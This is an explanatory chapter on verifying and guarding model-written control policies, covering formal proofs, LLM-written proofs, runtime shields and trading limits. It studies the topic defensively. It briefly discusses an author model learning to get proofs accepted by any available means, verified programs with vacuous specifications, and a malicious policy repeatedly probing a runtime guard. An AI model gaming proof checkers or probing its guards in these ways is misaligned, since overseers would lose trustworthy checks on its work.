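A policy that passes 3,000 simulator runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.1%. A formal check can rule out some failures completely, because it is a computer-checked proof that a property holds for every input or state covered by the stated assumptions. Interval analysis and constraint solvers can work from the policy's code and the ranges of its inputs. Probabilistic model checking also needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each event.

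### Interval analysis

Interval analysis replaces each input with its whole range and calculates the range of everything that depends on it. Suppose that the trading rule's signal lies between −1 and 1, and the reported position between −1,000 and 1,000 shares:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| `s` | −1 to 1 |
| `reported_position` | −1,000 to 1,000 |
| `target = 1000 * s` | −1,000 to 1,000 |
| `order = target - reported_position` | −2,000 to 2,000 |

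The largest purchase occurs when the target is highest and the position is lowest, and the largest sale occurs when the target is lowest and the position is highest. This proves that no order exceeds 2,000 shares in either direction if the reported position stays within 1,000.

The method is fast, but it ignores how quantities are related. If every order fills at once, the new position is the old position plus the order. Adding the two ranges gives −3,000 to 3,000. The true range is −1,000 to 1,000, because the rule subtracts the old position and the trade adds it back, leaving the target. The wider range is too loose to prove that the policy stays within the 1,000-share position limit, so a failed interval check doesn't mean a policy is unsafe.

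### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver such as Z3 takes these relationships into account. The overseer writes down the assumptions, the rule and the opposite of the requirement, and the solver looks for values that satisfy them all. With p as the reported position, the query for purchases is

−1 ≤ s ≤ 1, −1,000 ≤ p ≤ 1,000, order = 1,000 × s − p, order > 2,000

No values satisfy all four conditions, which proves the limit. A matching query covers sales. If the overseer replaces 2,000 with 500, Z3 returns a counterexample, such as s = 1 and p = −1,000, where the rule buys 2,000 shares. Z3 can also prove the position limit that interval analysis could not, because it can derive that p + order always equals 1,000 × s.

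Some requirements compare two situations. To check that a higher signal never makes the rule buy less, the overseer gives Z3 two copies of the rule with the same position and different signals, and asks for a case where the higher signal leads to the smaller order. Z3 proves that no such case exists. On more complicated code, a solver may run out of time before reaching an answer.

### When reports arrive late

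In the earlier simulation with ten-second delays, the reported position reached 4,000 shares at second 13 and the rule sold 3,000. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof only covers reported positions within 1,000 shares and the delay pushed the reported position past that limit.

The overseer can ask where that assumption came from. If every order fills in full and reaches the records before the next decision, each order takes the firm exactly to its target, so a firm that starts within 1,000 shares stays there. This argument fails after a single order if the report of that order is late. Z3 can find the fault if the overseer gives the actual position its own variable, a, instead of assuming that it equals p. If the overseer then checks whether a + order can exceed 1,000, Z3 can return a = 1,000, p = 0 and s = 1, which takes the firm to 2,000 shares, as happened at second 1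 of the simulation.

We can prove more about the version of the rule that counts unreported orders. If u is the total of those orders, the actual position is p + u, and the rule orders 1,000 × s − (p + u). The new position is therefore 1,000 × s, however late the reports are. The proof still assumes that every order fills at once and in full. If the exchange rejected an order and the rule went on counting it, p + u would be wrong, but the firm can check its logs for rejected orders.

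### Probabilistic model checking

A probabilistic model checker finds every state a policy can reach and the probability of each step, then calculates how likely a property is to hold. Suppose the signal stays at 0.4 and the original rule has just bought its first 400 shares. Each second, the records update to show the purchase with probability 0.9 and otherwise still show a position of 0.

| Current state | Probability 0.9 | Probability 0.1 |
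|---|---|---|
| Firm holds 400, records show 0 | Records catch up | Rule buys 400 more |
| Firm holds 800, records show 0 | Records catch up | Rule buys 400 more, and the firm breaks its 1,000-share limit |

Let x₄₀₀ and x₈₀₀ be the probabilities that the records catch up before the firm breaks the limit. Then

x₈₀₀ = 0.9

x₄₀₀ = 0.9 + 0.1 × x₈₀₀ = 0.99

A requirement can be written as P≥0.99(¬breach U caught_up), meaning that with probability at least 0.99 there is no breach until the records catch up. The rule barely meets this requirement. But delays often come in clusters. If one late update raises the chance of another to 0.5, x₈₀₀ falls to 0.5 and x₄₀₀ to 0.95, so the rule fails. Determining which figure is right requires data about the records.

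### An audit of 174 steel-rolling controllers

Siboni and colleagues used interval analysis and Z3 to audit every controller in two large pools. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the controllers in nearly all of their searches, with access to the simulator's source code and some notes on metallurgy. In each round it proposed three strategies in ordinary language, picked one and wrote it as a Python function, with up to three attempts to fix a crash. The system ran the function on eight jobs and gave the model a breakdown of the reward, which showed whether, for example, temperature was the weak point. The model usually made small changes to its best controller so far, but after several rounds without improvement it had to try a fundamentally different approach.

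The researchers ran 52 such searches, totaling 730 rounds. Half of the searches found their best controller by round 4, and only one found the best controller overall. Searches of 10 to 20 rounds made the best use of the budget, but this was clear only in hindsight. The researchers therefore tried a standard restart schedule that mixes many short searches with a few long ones. In 160 rounds over about four hours, it reached a reward of 51.6 on the eight jobs, compared with 55.5 for the best of the 52 searches. The audit covered 156 controllers from this schedule and 18 from the search that had found the best one.

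| Audit layer | What it does | Result for the best controller |
|---|---|---|
| Code structure and security | Looks for forbidden imports, missing outputs, unguarded divisions and similar faults without running the code | 27 of 29 checks passed, 2 warnings |
| Interval analysis | Calculates the range of each output | 8 of 9 checks passed, 1 warning |
| Formal requirements | Supplies 11 requirements for the solver and the tests | No separate checks |
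| Z3 | Tries to prove requirements for all inputs in stated ranges | 3 proved, 7 left to the tests |
| Randomised tests | Runs the controller on 207 inputs | 17 of 17 checks passed |

For all 174 controllers, Z3 proved that no pass makes the slab thinner than its target, exceeds the mill's limit on a single reduction or has a negative reduction. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller and at most 0.24 seconds.

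This perfect record depended little on the controllers' own logic. The simulator gives each controller a list of permitted reductions, and Z3 proved the three properties by showing that everything on the list satisfies them. Randomised tests checked whether controllers chose from the list, and the simulator enforced this anyway. Requirements that depended more on a controller's own logic were harder to prove. Z3 proved for 98 controllers that smaller steel grains never lead to a shorter wait, and for 45 that a higher force never leads to faster rolling. It found counterexamples to the force requirement for two controllers. The remaining cases relied on the tests, mostly because the software that translates Python for Z3 couldn't handle list operations or helper functions.

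#### The controller that stopped making progress

The best controller stalled on 5 of the 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one of these, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. At a thickness of 5.400015 mm, it had 3.400015 mm left to remove, which was 0.000015 mm over its limit of 3.4 mm per pass, so its rule for the final pass did not apply. Another rule then requested a pass of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so the thickness did not change, and the controller repeated the request until the simulation ended.

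Siboni and colleagues propose a one-line progress requirement that would have caught the fault. If at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is permitted, the controller must request at least 1 mm. This prevents the stall but still allows slow work. A controller could satisfy the requirement with 98 passes of 1 mm each, although the simulation stops after 25 passes.

To prove that a policy finishes on time, the overseer can look for a quantity that falls fast enough at every step. Suppose the trading rule limits each order to 500 shares and its records are always current. While the signal is constant, the distance between the position and the target starts at no more than 2,000 shares and falls by 500 with each order until the last one closes the gap. The firm therefore reaches its target in at most four orders, which meets the five-second requirement.

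The requirements also left out the limits on force and torque. The best controller breached those limits 13 times, and 11 of the breaches were of the torque limit. Proving that a controller respects these limits would require a model of how the steel responds to each pass.

#### Proofs based on stale values

The audit tool at first "proved" for 63 controllers, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. The translator had kept old values when it met code that it couldn't follow. In simplified form, the problem looked like this:

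```python
reduction = 0
reduction = choose(permitted)    # the translator skips this line
return reduction
```

Z3 then checked a reduction that was always 0, which never gets smaller. In fact, the best controller's requested reduction fell from 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm to 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. Siboni and colleagues changed the translator so that it treats such values as unknown, and the tool no longer produced any of the 63 proofs. They also found that the tool had proved the requirement on waiting times for all 174 controllers by comparing a fixed formula with itself. The corrected figure is the 98 given above.

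In both cases, Z3's results were correct for the queries it was given, but those queries were not about the controllers. The researchers found the errors when they ran the audit on the whole pool. An overseer can look for similar errors by planting a fault in a policy and checking whether the proof still succeeds.

#### Choosing from several controllers

Simulating a job takes well under a second, so a plant could try several audited controllers on each new job and use the one that does best. Siboni and colleagues used the 81 familiar jobs to select groups of four controllers, then tested the groups on the 42 unfamiliar jobs. The group from the smaller pool completed 41 jobs, compared with 37 for the best single controller. The group from the larger pool completed all 42. The hand-written controller completed 40, but its average reward was 37.2, compared with 58.7 and 59.9 for the two groups.

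This is a practical remedy for a stall that no written requirement covers, because the stall appears in simulation before any steel is rolled. It relies on the simulator being accurate for each new job, and all of the evidence comes from one simulated process.

### Checking networks that a model wrote

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) combined weight-space programming, in which a model writes a network's weights as text, with the model checker Storm. The networks can express exact rules because of how their units work. A unit computes relu(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole-number input f and a threshold c, the expression

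relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

equals 1 if f is at least c and 0 if it is lower. With a threshold of 4, a fuel level of 6 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a fuel level of 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0. By combining such switches, a model can write a rule such as "if the fuel is low, drive to the gas station" directly into the weights.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The author model receives a program that describes the environment, the property to satisfy and the shape of the network. It writes all the weights and lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends in each. Software runs the network on these states and sends back any mismatches.
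2. Storm calculates the best actions for every state. The model sees where its network chooses differently and edits the weights, for up to five rounds. The system keeps the most accurate network. This step is optional.
3. Storm calculates the probability that the network satisfies the property. If the probability is too low, the model sees it along with a sample of the network's decisions, and edits the weights again. After at most five checks, the system returns the best network that Storm has checked.

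Gross tried two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, three times each on three environments, for a total of 18 runs. The environments were an icy 4 × 4 grid with 17 states, a 5 × 5 grid with 8,560 states where a taxi has to complete two jobs and refuel on the way, and a toy stock market with 14,551 states where prices change by at most one unit at a time. All 18 networks reached the highest possible probability of success in step 1, so none needed Storm's feedback.

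In six further runs, the taxi had to meet a harder requirement, which was to complete both jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. In one of these runs, the first network met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. Step 2 raised this accuracy to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored it to 1. As with distilled policies, which states the network gets wrong matters more than how many, and the accuracy figure includes many states that the taxi never visits.

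A proof also covers only the task it describes. Six networks were written for the original two-job task. When Gross added a third job, four of them still succeeded with certainty and two always failed.

The environments are very small. The largest, the taxi with three jobs, has 16,496 states, and no network had more than two hidden layers of 32 units. The models also received a complete description of each environment, which a trading firm could not provide for a real market. Even the firm's records allow too many combinations for Storm to list. If ten orders are unreported and each can be any whole number from −2,000 to 2,000, there are about 10³⁶ combinations. The algebra for the improved trading rule covers them all in one line.

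### The case for demanding proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), makes the best-known case for requiring proofs from AI developers. It proposes that a safety-critical AI system should come with a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, given the model. The proposal covers AI systems in general, but it suits authored policies well because they are fixed before release and often small.

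One attraction of proofs is that the overseer doesn't have to trust the policy's author. *Automation and Validation*, a blog post on checking AI output, points out that a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof) will reject an incorrect proof no matter who wrote it. There is also some practical evidence for formal verification from a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

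Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has funded work on this idea since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 its director set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann). AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for proofs. It also concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

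ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient. It is starting with cybersecurity, and ARIA hopes to extend the work later to energy grids, supply chains and medical devices. The tools were fully funded by May 2026, and ARIA invited further funding applications on the programme's page until 1 July. The change of plan reflects a judgement about politics and timing, so it is not evidence that the original technical idea failed.

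### Objections about models, scale and people

Critics of such proofs often start with the environment model. *Automation and Validation* describes formally verified collision-avoidance software that its author looked into while working for Amazon's drone programme. The software was guaranteed to work only under conditions such as two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, and aircraft that predictable would hardly need it.

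One reply is to make weaker assumptions. The improved trading rule is safe for any reporting delay, so nobody has to predict the delay. The assumptions can also use ranges instead of exact probabilities. If the chance of a second late update is between 0.1 and 0.5, the original rule's probability of staying within the limit is between 0.95 and 0.99, so the overseer can rely on at least 0.95. Ammann wants tools that support this kind of uncertainty, along with monitors that detect when the real world departs from the model. Weaker assumptions make proofs more reliable but harder to find, and they don't help with a condition that nobody thought to include, such as rejected orders.

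Scale is a problem because each added quantity multiplies the number of states. Ammann accepts that a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. The programme hopes to use certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The shrinking distance between the trading firm's position and its target is a simple example. For a power grid, an AI system could search for a suitable quantity, possibly computed by another neural network, and a small trusted program could check it. It is not yet known whether this will work for systems that large.

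Human behaviour may be the hardest part to model. Whether the trading firm loses more than $5,000 in a day depends on what other traders do, and no known equations describe that reliably. The overseer can still prove properties that don't depend on other people. If the firm never holds more than 1,000 shares, a $1 fall in the price costs it at most $1,000, whatever caused the fall. The overseer has to use market data and tests to estimate how often such falls occur.

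People also disagree about which risks are acceptable, and a proof can't resolve that. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that correctness gets harder to define the closer software is to its users. It recommends that developers stop describing software as "formally verified" and instead list the properties they proved and the assumptions behind the proofs. For the trading rule, this list would fit on half a page.

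### Code that arrives with a proof

Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years, which made them too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the company Theorem. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (November 2026) described how Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that this work covered a small program for one-to-one messaging, not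 Signal's whole code library.

A computer checks these proofs, so nobody has to read them. In the work on the 123 libraries, the specification came from fuzz harnesses, which are existing test programs that feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs. Claude had to prove that the harness never fails. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), people still have to trust that the harness tests the right things, that the models of the processor and operating system are accurate, and that the proof checker and the computer running it work properly. *Pre-QED* also questions whether harnesses written for testing are suitable as specifications.

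These results weaken the scale objection for software. They are less informative about physical systems and markets, because a steel slab or a stock exchange has no equivalent of the specification in which engineers define exactly what each processor instruction should do.

#### What "verified" can leave out

Models have also become better at filling in missing proof steps. On DafnyBench, a set of programs with their proof hints removed, the best success rate rose from about 68% to 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). But the benchmark supplies the specification, so it doesn't test whether a model can write a good one.

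*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model writes everything, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny program can include an "ensures" clause, which states what must be true of its result. Without one, the verifier still checks things like whether the program finishes, but not whether it gives the right answer.

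The researchers rebuilt an existing system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on short programming tasks. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no "ensures" clause. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a separate specification. The original system was not designed to prove answers correct, so the mistake is treating the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness. A clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so the 1.9% may understate how many proofs were useful.

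In the researchers' own system, every proof had to refer to a specification, but between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. The researchers give an example of how this can happen. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires a result of at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

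#### Faults outside the proof

The software around a proof can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a verified compression program written in Lean. The proof did not cover Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run, and the tests found a memory error there.

Errors in the proof checker itself are rarer but potentially more serious. *Automation and Validation* argues that they are unlikely to cause trouble, because a wrong proof would have to hit an unknown bug by chance. That reasoning is weaker for an author model that has learned to get its proofs accepted by any available means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, notes that Lean has already had a bug that could make it accept false statements, and recommends extra tests for AI-written proofs.

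Another defence is to prove that the checker is correct. *Keel* (2026) does this for a checker of programs that run inside an operating system's core. Each program comes with its own proof of safety. The researchers gave Keel and a rival checker, which nobody had proved correct, about 64 million deliberately altered proofs. Keel never crashed, while the tests exposed several bugs in the rival.

#### What remains expensive

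As models take over the writing of proofs, a larger share of the work goes into the specification and the environment model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec*, on the blog of a company that sells verification services. The company has an interest in the claim, but Vempaty and colleagues' results support it.

Proofs that take little work to produce are also easier to repeat. Lorica (2026) argues in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that they could speed up AI coding, because an agent can rewrite a program freely as long as the proof still holds. His example is a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. Lorica doesn't measure the speedup, but the argument suits small policies well. Once the trading firm has written down its position limit and its assumptions about how orders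 fill, the author model can submit a new proof with every version of the rule. The risk manager has to review the assumptions again only when the market or the firm's records change.

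## Checking decisions at runtime

A proof about the trading rule holds only as long as its assumptions do, and these might fail at any time, for example if the exchange starts rejecting orders. The overseer therefore also needs a way to check the policy's decisions while it runs, but many authored policies act too quickly for a person to approve each one.

### Why people can't approve each decision

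A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 234,000 in a 6.5-hour trading session. If software flags 0.1% of them for a person who spends two minutes on each, reviewing the 234 flagged decisions takes 7.8 hours, longer than the session. The approvals would also come too late. The invented trading rule makes only one decision a second, but it would make 120 more while a person spent two minutes on one order, and the price would probably have moved by then.

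The firm has three other options:

| Method | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Before the action | Far too slow for frequent decisions |
| Alert | Shortly after the action | Harm can grow until somebody responds |
| Automatic blocking | Before the action | Stops only what the written limits cover, and can stop good actions |
| Later sampling | Hours or days afterwards | Prevents only repetition, and easily misses rare faults |

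Alerts can be slow even when they meet the legal standard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), which sets rules for algorithmic trading firms in the EU, requires alerts within five seconds. In the earlier simulation with ten-second reporting delays, the firm would hold 7,000 shares five seconds after it first breached the position limit, and someone would still need time to read the alert.

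Random sampling can miss rare faults. If 0.1% of the 234,000 decisions are faulty, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including a faulty one. As with the simulator runs, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000, which would take 100 hours to read.

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board also consider overall accountability more important than human approval. For fast policies, this means people choose the limits and are accountable for them, while software applies them.

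### Shields

A runtime guard can be as simple as a rule that refuses any order above 500 shares. The model-written permission rules described earlier mostly work like this. But some actions do no immediate harm and still make later harm unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, so a guard that waits for a violation would act too late.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a guard that plans ahead, which they call a shield:

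1. Write the safety requirement in a form that a computer can check after every step.
2. Write a rough environment model that lists everything that could happen after each action.
3. Combine the two into a game, in which the environment can choose any outcome that the model allows and the policy then chooses an action.
4. Find every state from which the environment could force a violation, however well the policy plays. The remaining states are safe.
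5. At runtime, allow any action that is certain to lead to a safe state, and replace all others.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and a computer built the shield in less than a second. The shield stops the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3.

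This kind of shield suits authored policies well because it works on a finished policy and needs access only to the proposed action and the relevant part of the state. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on policies that were still learning. In these tests, a simulated car with a shield never crashed, and a shielded policy for the game Seaquest followed two safety rules without losing any performance.

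The main drawback, as Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, is that somebody has to supply the model. If the tank starts leaking 3 litres a second, its behaviour falls outside the model and the guarantee no longer applies.

Newer tools reduce this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model from a simulated environment, so users don't have to write or even inspect it. This is convenient for research, but an overseer responsible for a real machine should still inspect the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the model from experience. In most of its test environments, the resulting shield allowed about as many violations as one built from the true model. The policy's reward fell when the shield first changed and recovered as the policy adapted. A fixed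 policy can't adapt, so a firm that updates a shield should retest the policy with the new version.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex design, from the 1990s, pairs a complex policy with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. The policy stays in control as long as the backup could still rescue the system. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, built this kind of guard for a simulated pendulum that has to stay within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. At each step, the guard simulates the policy's proposed action and then up to 100 steps under the backup, which simply pushes back in proportion to the tilt. The policy's action goes ahead if the pendulum would stay within its limit, and otherwise the backup takes over.

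A braking car shows how early the switch has to happen. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 5 m/s², and starts to slow 0.5 seconds after the command. With v as the speed, t as the delay and b as the braking rate, the distance it needs is

v × t + v² / (2b) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The guard must therefore act with at least 50 metres left. If it acts at 45 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. If it checks only every 0.1 seconds, it must allow another 2 metres, because the car travels that far between checks. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres, so a guard set for a dry road will act too late.

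### Control barrier functions

A Simplex guard leaves the policy alone until the last safe moment and then takes full control. A control barrier function makes smaller corrections earlier. It is a number, h, that is positive when there is room to spare and reaches zero at the edge of safety. For the car, h can be the distance left, d, minus the stopping distance, with 10 metres reserved for the delay:

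h = d − 10 − v² / 10

The guard then requires that

rate of change of h + α × h ≥ 0

so h can fall quickly while it is large but has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant α sets how cautious the guard is. Among the actions that meet this condition, the guard chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition limits the car's acceleration to 5 × (0.5h / v − 1). At 20 m/s, the two designs compare as follows:

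| Distance left | h | Simplex guard | Barrier guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 | Does nothing | Allows acceleration of up to 1.25 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 | Does nothing | Allows no acceleration |
| 70 m | 20 | Does nothing | Requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Requires braking at 5 m/s² |

The barrier guard changes nothing if the policy is already braking hard enough. Its corrections are smoother, which suits machines that shouldn't stop abruptly, but it intervenes more often.

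### When the guarantee doesn't depend on the policy

Ideally, the author model could submit a new version of the policy without anyone repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that make this possible. The guard must compute the whole set of permitted actions from its own information, without relying on the policy's claims. Every action must pass through the guard before reaching the machine. If the policy proposes an action outside the set, a fallback that engineers have already verified must take over.

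Under these conditions, the probability of a violation is at most

Γ + Σε + η

where Γ is the probability that the guard is wrong about the state, Σε adds up the probabilities of an error in its calculations at each step, and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. The policy does not appear in the formula, so even a malicious one can't raise the bound. A simple comparison with a fixed limit makes no random errors, which removes the middle term. Shields, Simplex and barrier guards all fit this scheme if they see the true state and have a correct model.

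A guard that judges each proposal separately, with some chance of error, may eventually allow an unsafe action if the policy keeps proposing them. Suppose a guard wrongly allows 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, after ten attempts and about 92% after fifty. The trading rule would repeat its attempts without any intention to get round the guard. A blocked order leaves the reported position unchanged, so if the signal is also the same a second later, the rule proposes the same order again. A language model may answer differently each time, which is a reason to be careful about using one as a guard.

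### Results from robots and vehicles

Recent experiments suggest that guards prevent a lot of harm but don't make a poor policy good. When *CarryOn* (2026) added a geometric shield to a general-purpose robot policy, the share of runs with a safety violation, such as the robot touching something it should have avoided, fell from 71.1% to 22.7%. With safety training alone, the share was 52.6%.

The share of runs in which the robot finished its task without a violation rose only from 6.7% to 14.6%, while the share with neither a violation nor a finished task rose from about 22% to 63%. Most of the runs that the shield made safe therefore ended with the task unfinished.

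A guard can reduce unsafe behaviour without intervening often. *LabGuard* (2026) tested guards on a laboratory robot in a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. A filter on individual actions intervened at a rate of 2.1%, cut the violation rate by about two-thirds and raised the success rate from 10% to 30%. It also lengthened the task from 24.1 to 26.5 seconds. All the success rates in the experiment are multiples of 10%, which suggests there were few runs.

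Guarding a single machine usually takes little computing time. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which adds a guard to finished cruise-control policies, the policy and guard together took about 2 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor. Computing time grows when one guard has to coordinate many machines, because each pair could collide. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found that a barrier guard took 0.3 milliseconds for three simulated robots and 16.9 for twenty. The time for twenty robots was a third of that available for each decision, not counting the time needed to collect every robot's position.

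### Limits on trading orders

Nobody can reliably predict how other traders will respond, so financial markets have no equivalent of a braking distance, and guards there mostly enforce simple limits. The European Commission's rules require several of these limits before an order reaches an exchange. The table applies each to the trading rule when its signal stays at 1 and its records are ten seconds late, so it orders 1,000 shares every second. The specific limits are invented, and the last row goes beyond the standard limits on single orders.

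| Control | Example | Effect on the trading rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Block orders priced more than 5% from the last trade | None, because the prices are normal |
| Maximum order size | Block orders above 2,000 shares | None, because each order is for 1,000 |
| Maximum order value | Block orders above $200,000 | None, if the shares cost $50 each |
| Message limit | Allow at most ten messages a second | None, because the rule sends one |
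| Repeated-execution throttle | Switch off after five purchases in a row, until a designated employee restarts it | Stops the rule at 5,000 shares |
| Limit on filled plus outstanding orders | Block any order that could take the position beyond 3,000 shares either way | Blocks the fourth order |

The first four controls look for unusual orders, so they miss this fault because each order is normal and only the total is too large. The 3,000-share limit catches it because the first three purchases use up the whole allowance. A limit of 1,000 shares would enforce the specification's position limit and block the second order.

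#### Why ESMA wants limits on the total

In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator published a briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). It draws on a review that followed a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. The review found that most firms had runtime controls but set them up differently, and not always robustly. The briefing interprets binding rules but is not itself binding.

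Traders often split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, which exchanges receive one at a time. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the parent, to each child and to the running total of the children. Suppose a trader means to buy 10,000 shares but types 100,000, and software splits the order into 200 child orders of 500. A 2,000-share limit on each child order would let them all through, but a limit on the parent would stop the mistake before the first one was sent. The limit on the running total protects against a different fault, in which the parent is correct but the software keeps sending child orders after it has bought enough. Such a fault cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in 2012.

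The trading rule has no parent order because it makes a new decision every second. Its target of 1,000 shares serves the same purpose, so the firm has to compare that target with the total number of shares in all the orders sent.

If that total comes from the firm's delayed records, the guard will repeat the rule's mistake. The EU rules address this by requiring firms to include every order in the calculation as soon as they send it. The rules also require firms to compare their records with those of exchanges and brokers, which would reveal any rejected orders the guard was still counting.

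Even with a correct total, a runtime check limits the damage but doesn't fix the policy. With the 3,000-share limit, the trading rule stops buying at second 3. When the late reports arrive, it starts to sell, and by second 13 the firm has sold 2,000 borrowed shares. The position keeps swinging between the two limits until someone fixes the rule or switches it off.

#### Hard and soft blocks

ESMA requires these firms to have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A hard block stops an order, and no trader can get round it, either by changing the limit or by splitting the order. Any change to the limit has to involve the risk and compliance staff. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can override it, preferably by entering the order again.

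Soft blocks work better for people than for authored policies, because nobody can reconsider an order every second. For the trading rule, a soft block at 1,000 shares would mainly give an early warning, at the second order. Human approval is more practical for the rare order that a firm wants to send despite a hard block. The EU rules allow this only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

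ESMA also suggests writing hard limits into the trading algorithm where possible. When a model writes the algorithm, the firm should keep a second copy of each limit outside the algorithm, since the next version might accidentally change or drop the limit. The earlier fix, which capped purchases but not sales, shows how easily this can happen.

### Where guards fall short

A guard that checks each action separately can miss a large loss that builds up over many actions. Suppose a faulty policy buys 500 shares one second and sells them the next, losing one cent per share on each round trip. A guard that limits orders and positions to 500 shares would allow every trade, but after 11,700 round trips the firm would have lost $58,500 in a single day. A $5,000 limit on daily losses would stop the policy after about 33 minutes. The same problem arises with vehicles. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance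 Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most guards check whether each manoeuvre is safe, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its route with its remaining budget.

#### Wrong information

A guard that relies on the same faulty data as the policy can fail at the same moment. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the example of a corrupted camera feed that misleads both. Wan and colleagues proved that no clever design can fully make up for missing information. Let α be the probability that a guard allows an action when it is unsafe, β the probability that it refuses the same action when it is safe, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well its information distinguishes the two situations. Then

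α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose the firm's records show no shares whether it holds none or 3,000. A guard that uses only those records cannot distinguish the two cases, so δ = 0. If it allows at most 5% of the dangerous purchases, it must refuse at least 95% of the legitimate ones. Counting the orders sent avoids this tradeoff because it gives the guard information that the records lack.

Another approach is to allow only actions that are safe in every situation the data can't rule out. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) builds a shield that takes a set of possible states as input instead of a single best guess. The number of possible sets doubles with each added state, so 20 states give about a million sets. The shield can skip most of them by calculating its answer only for the sets that come up.

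#### No safe fallback

Blocking an action helps only if something safer can replace it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists up-to-date estimates of the state, a feasible correction and a fallback among the things a guard needs. Sometimes no feasible correction exists. Gadipudi and colleagues' robots could coast towards an obstacle so fast that no permitted acceleration met the barrier condition. Their guard then chose the action that violated the condition least. The cruise-control guard sometimes resorts to emergency braking, but its developers don't claim that this keeps the car safe.

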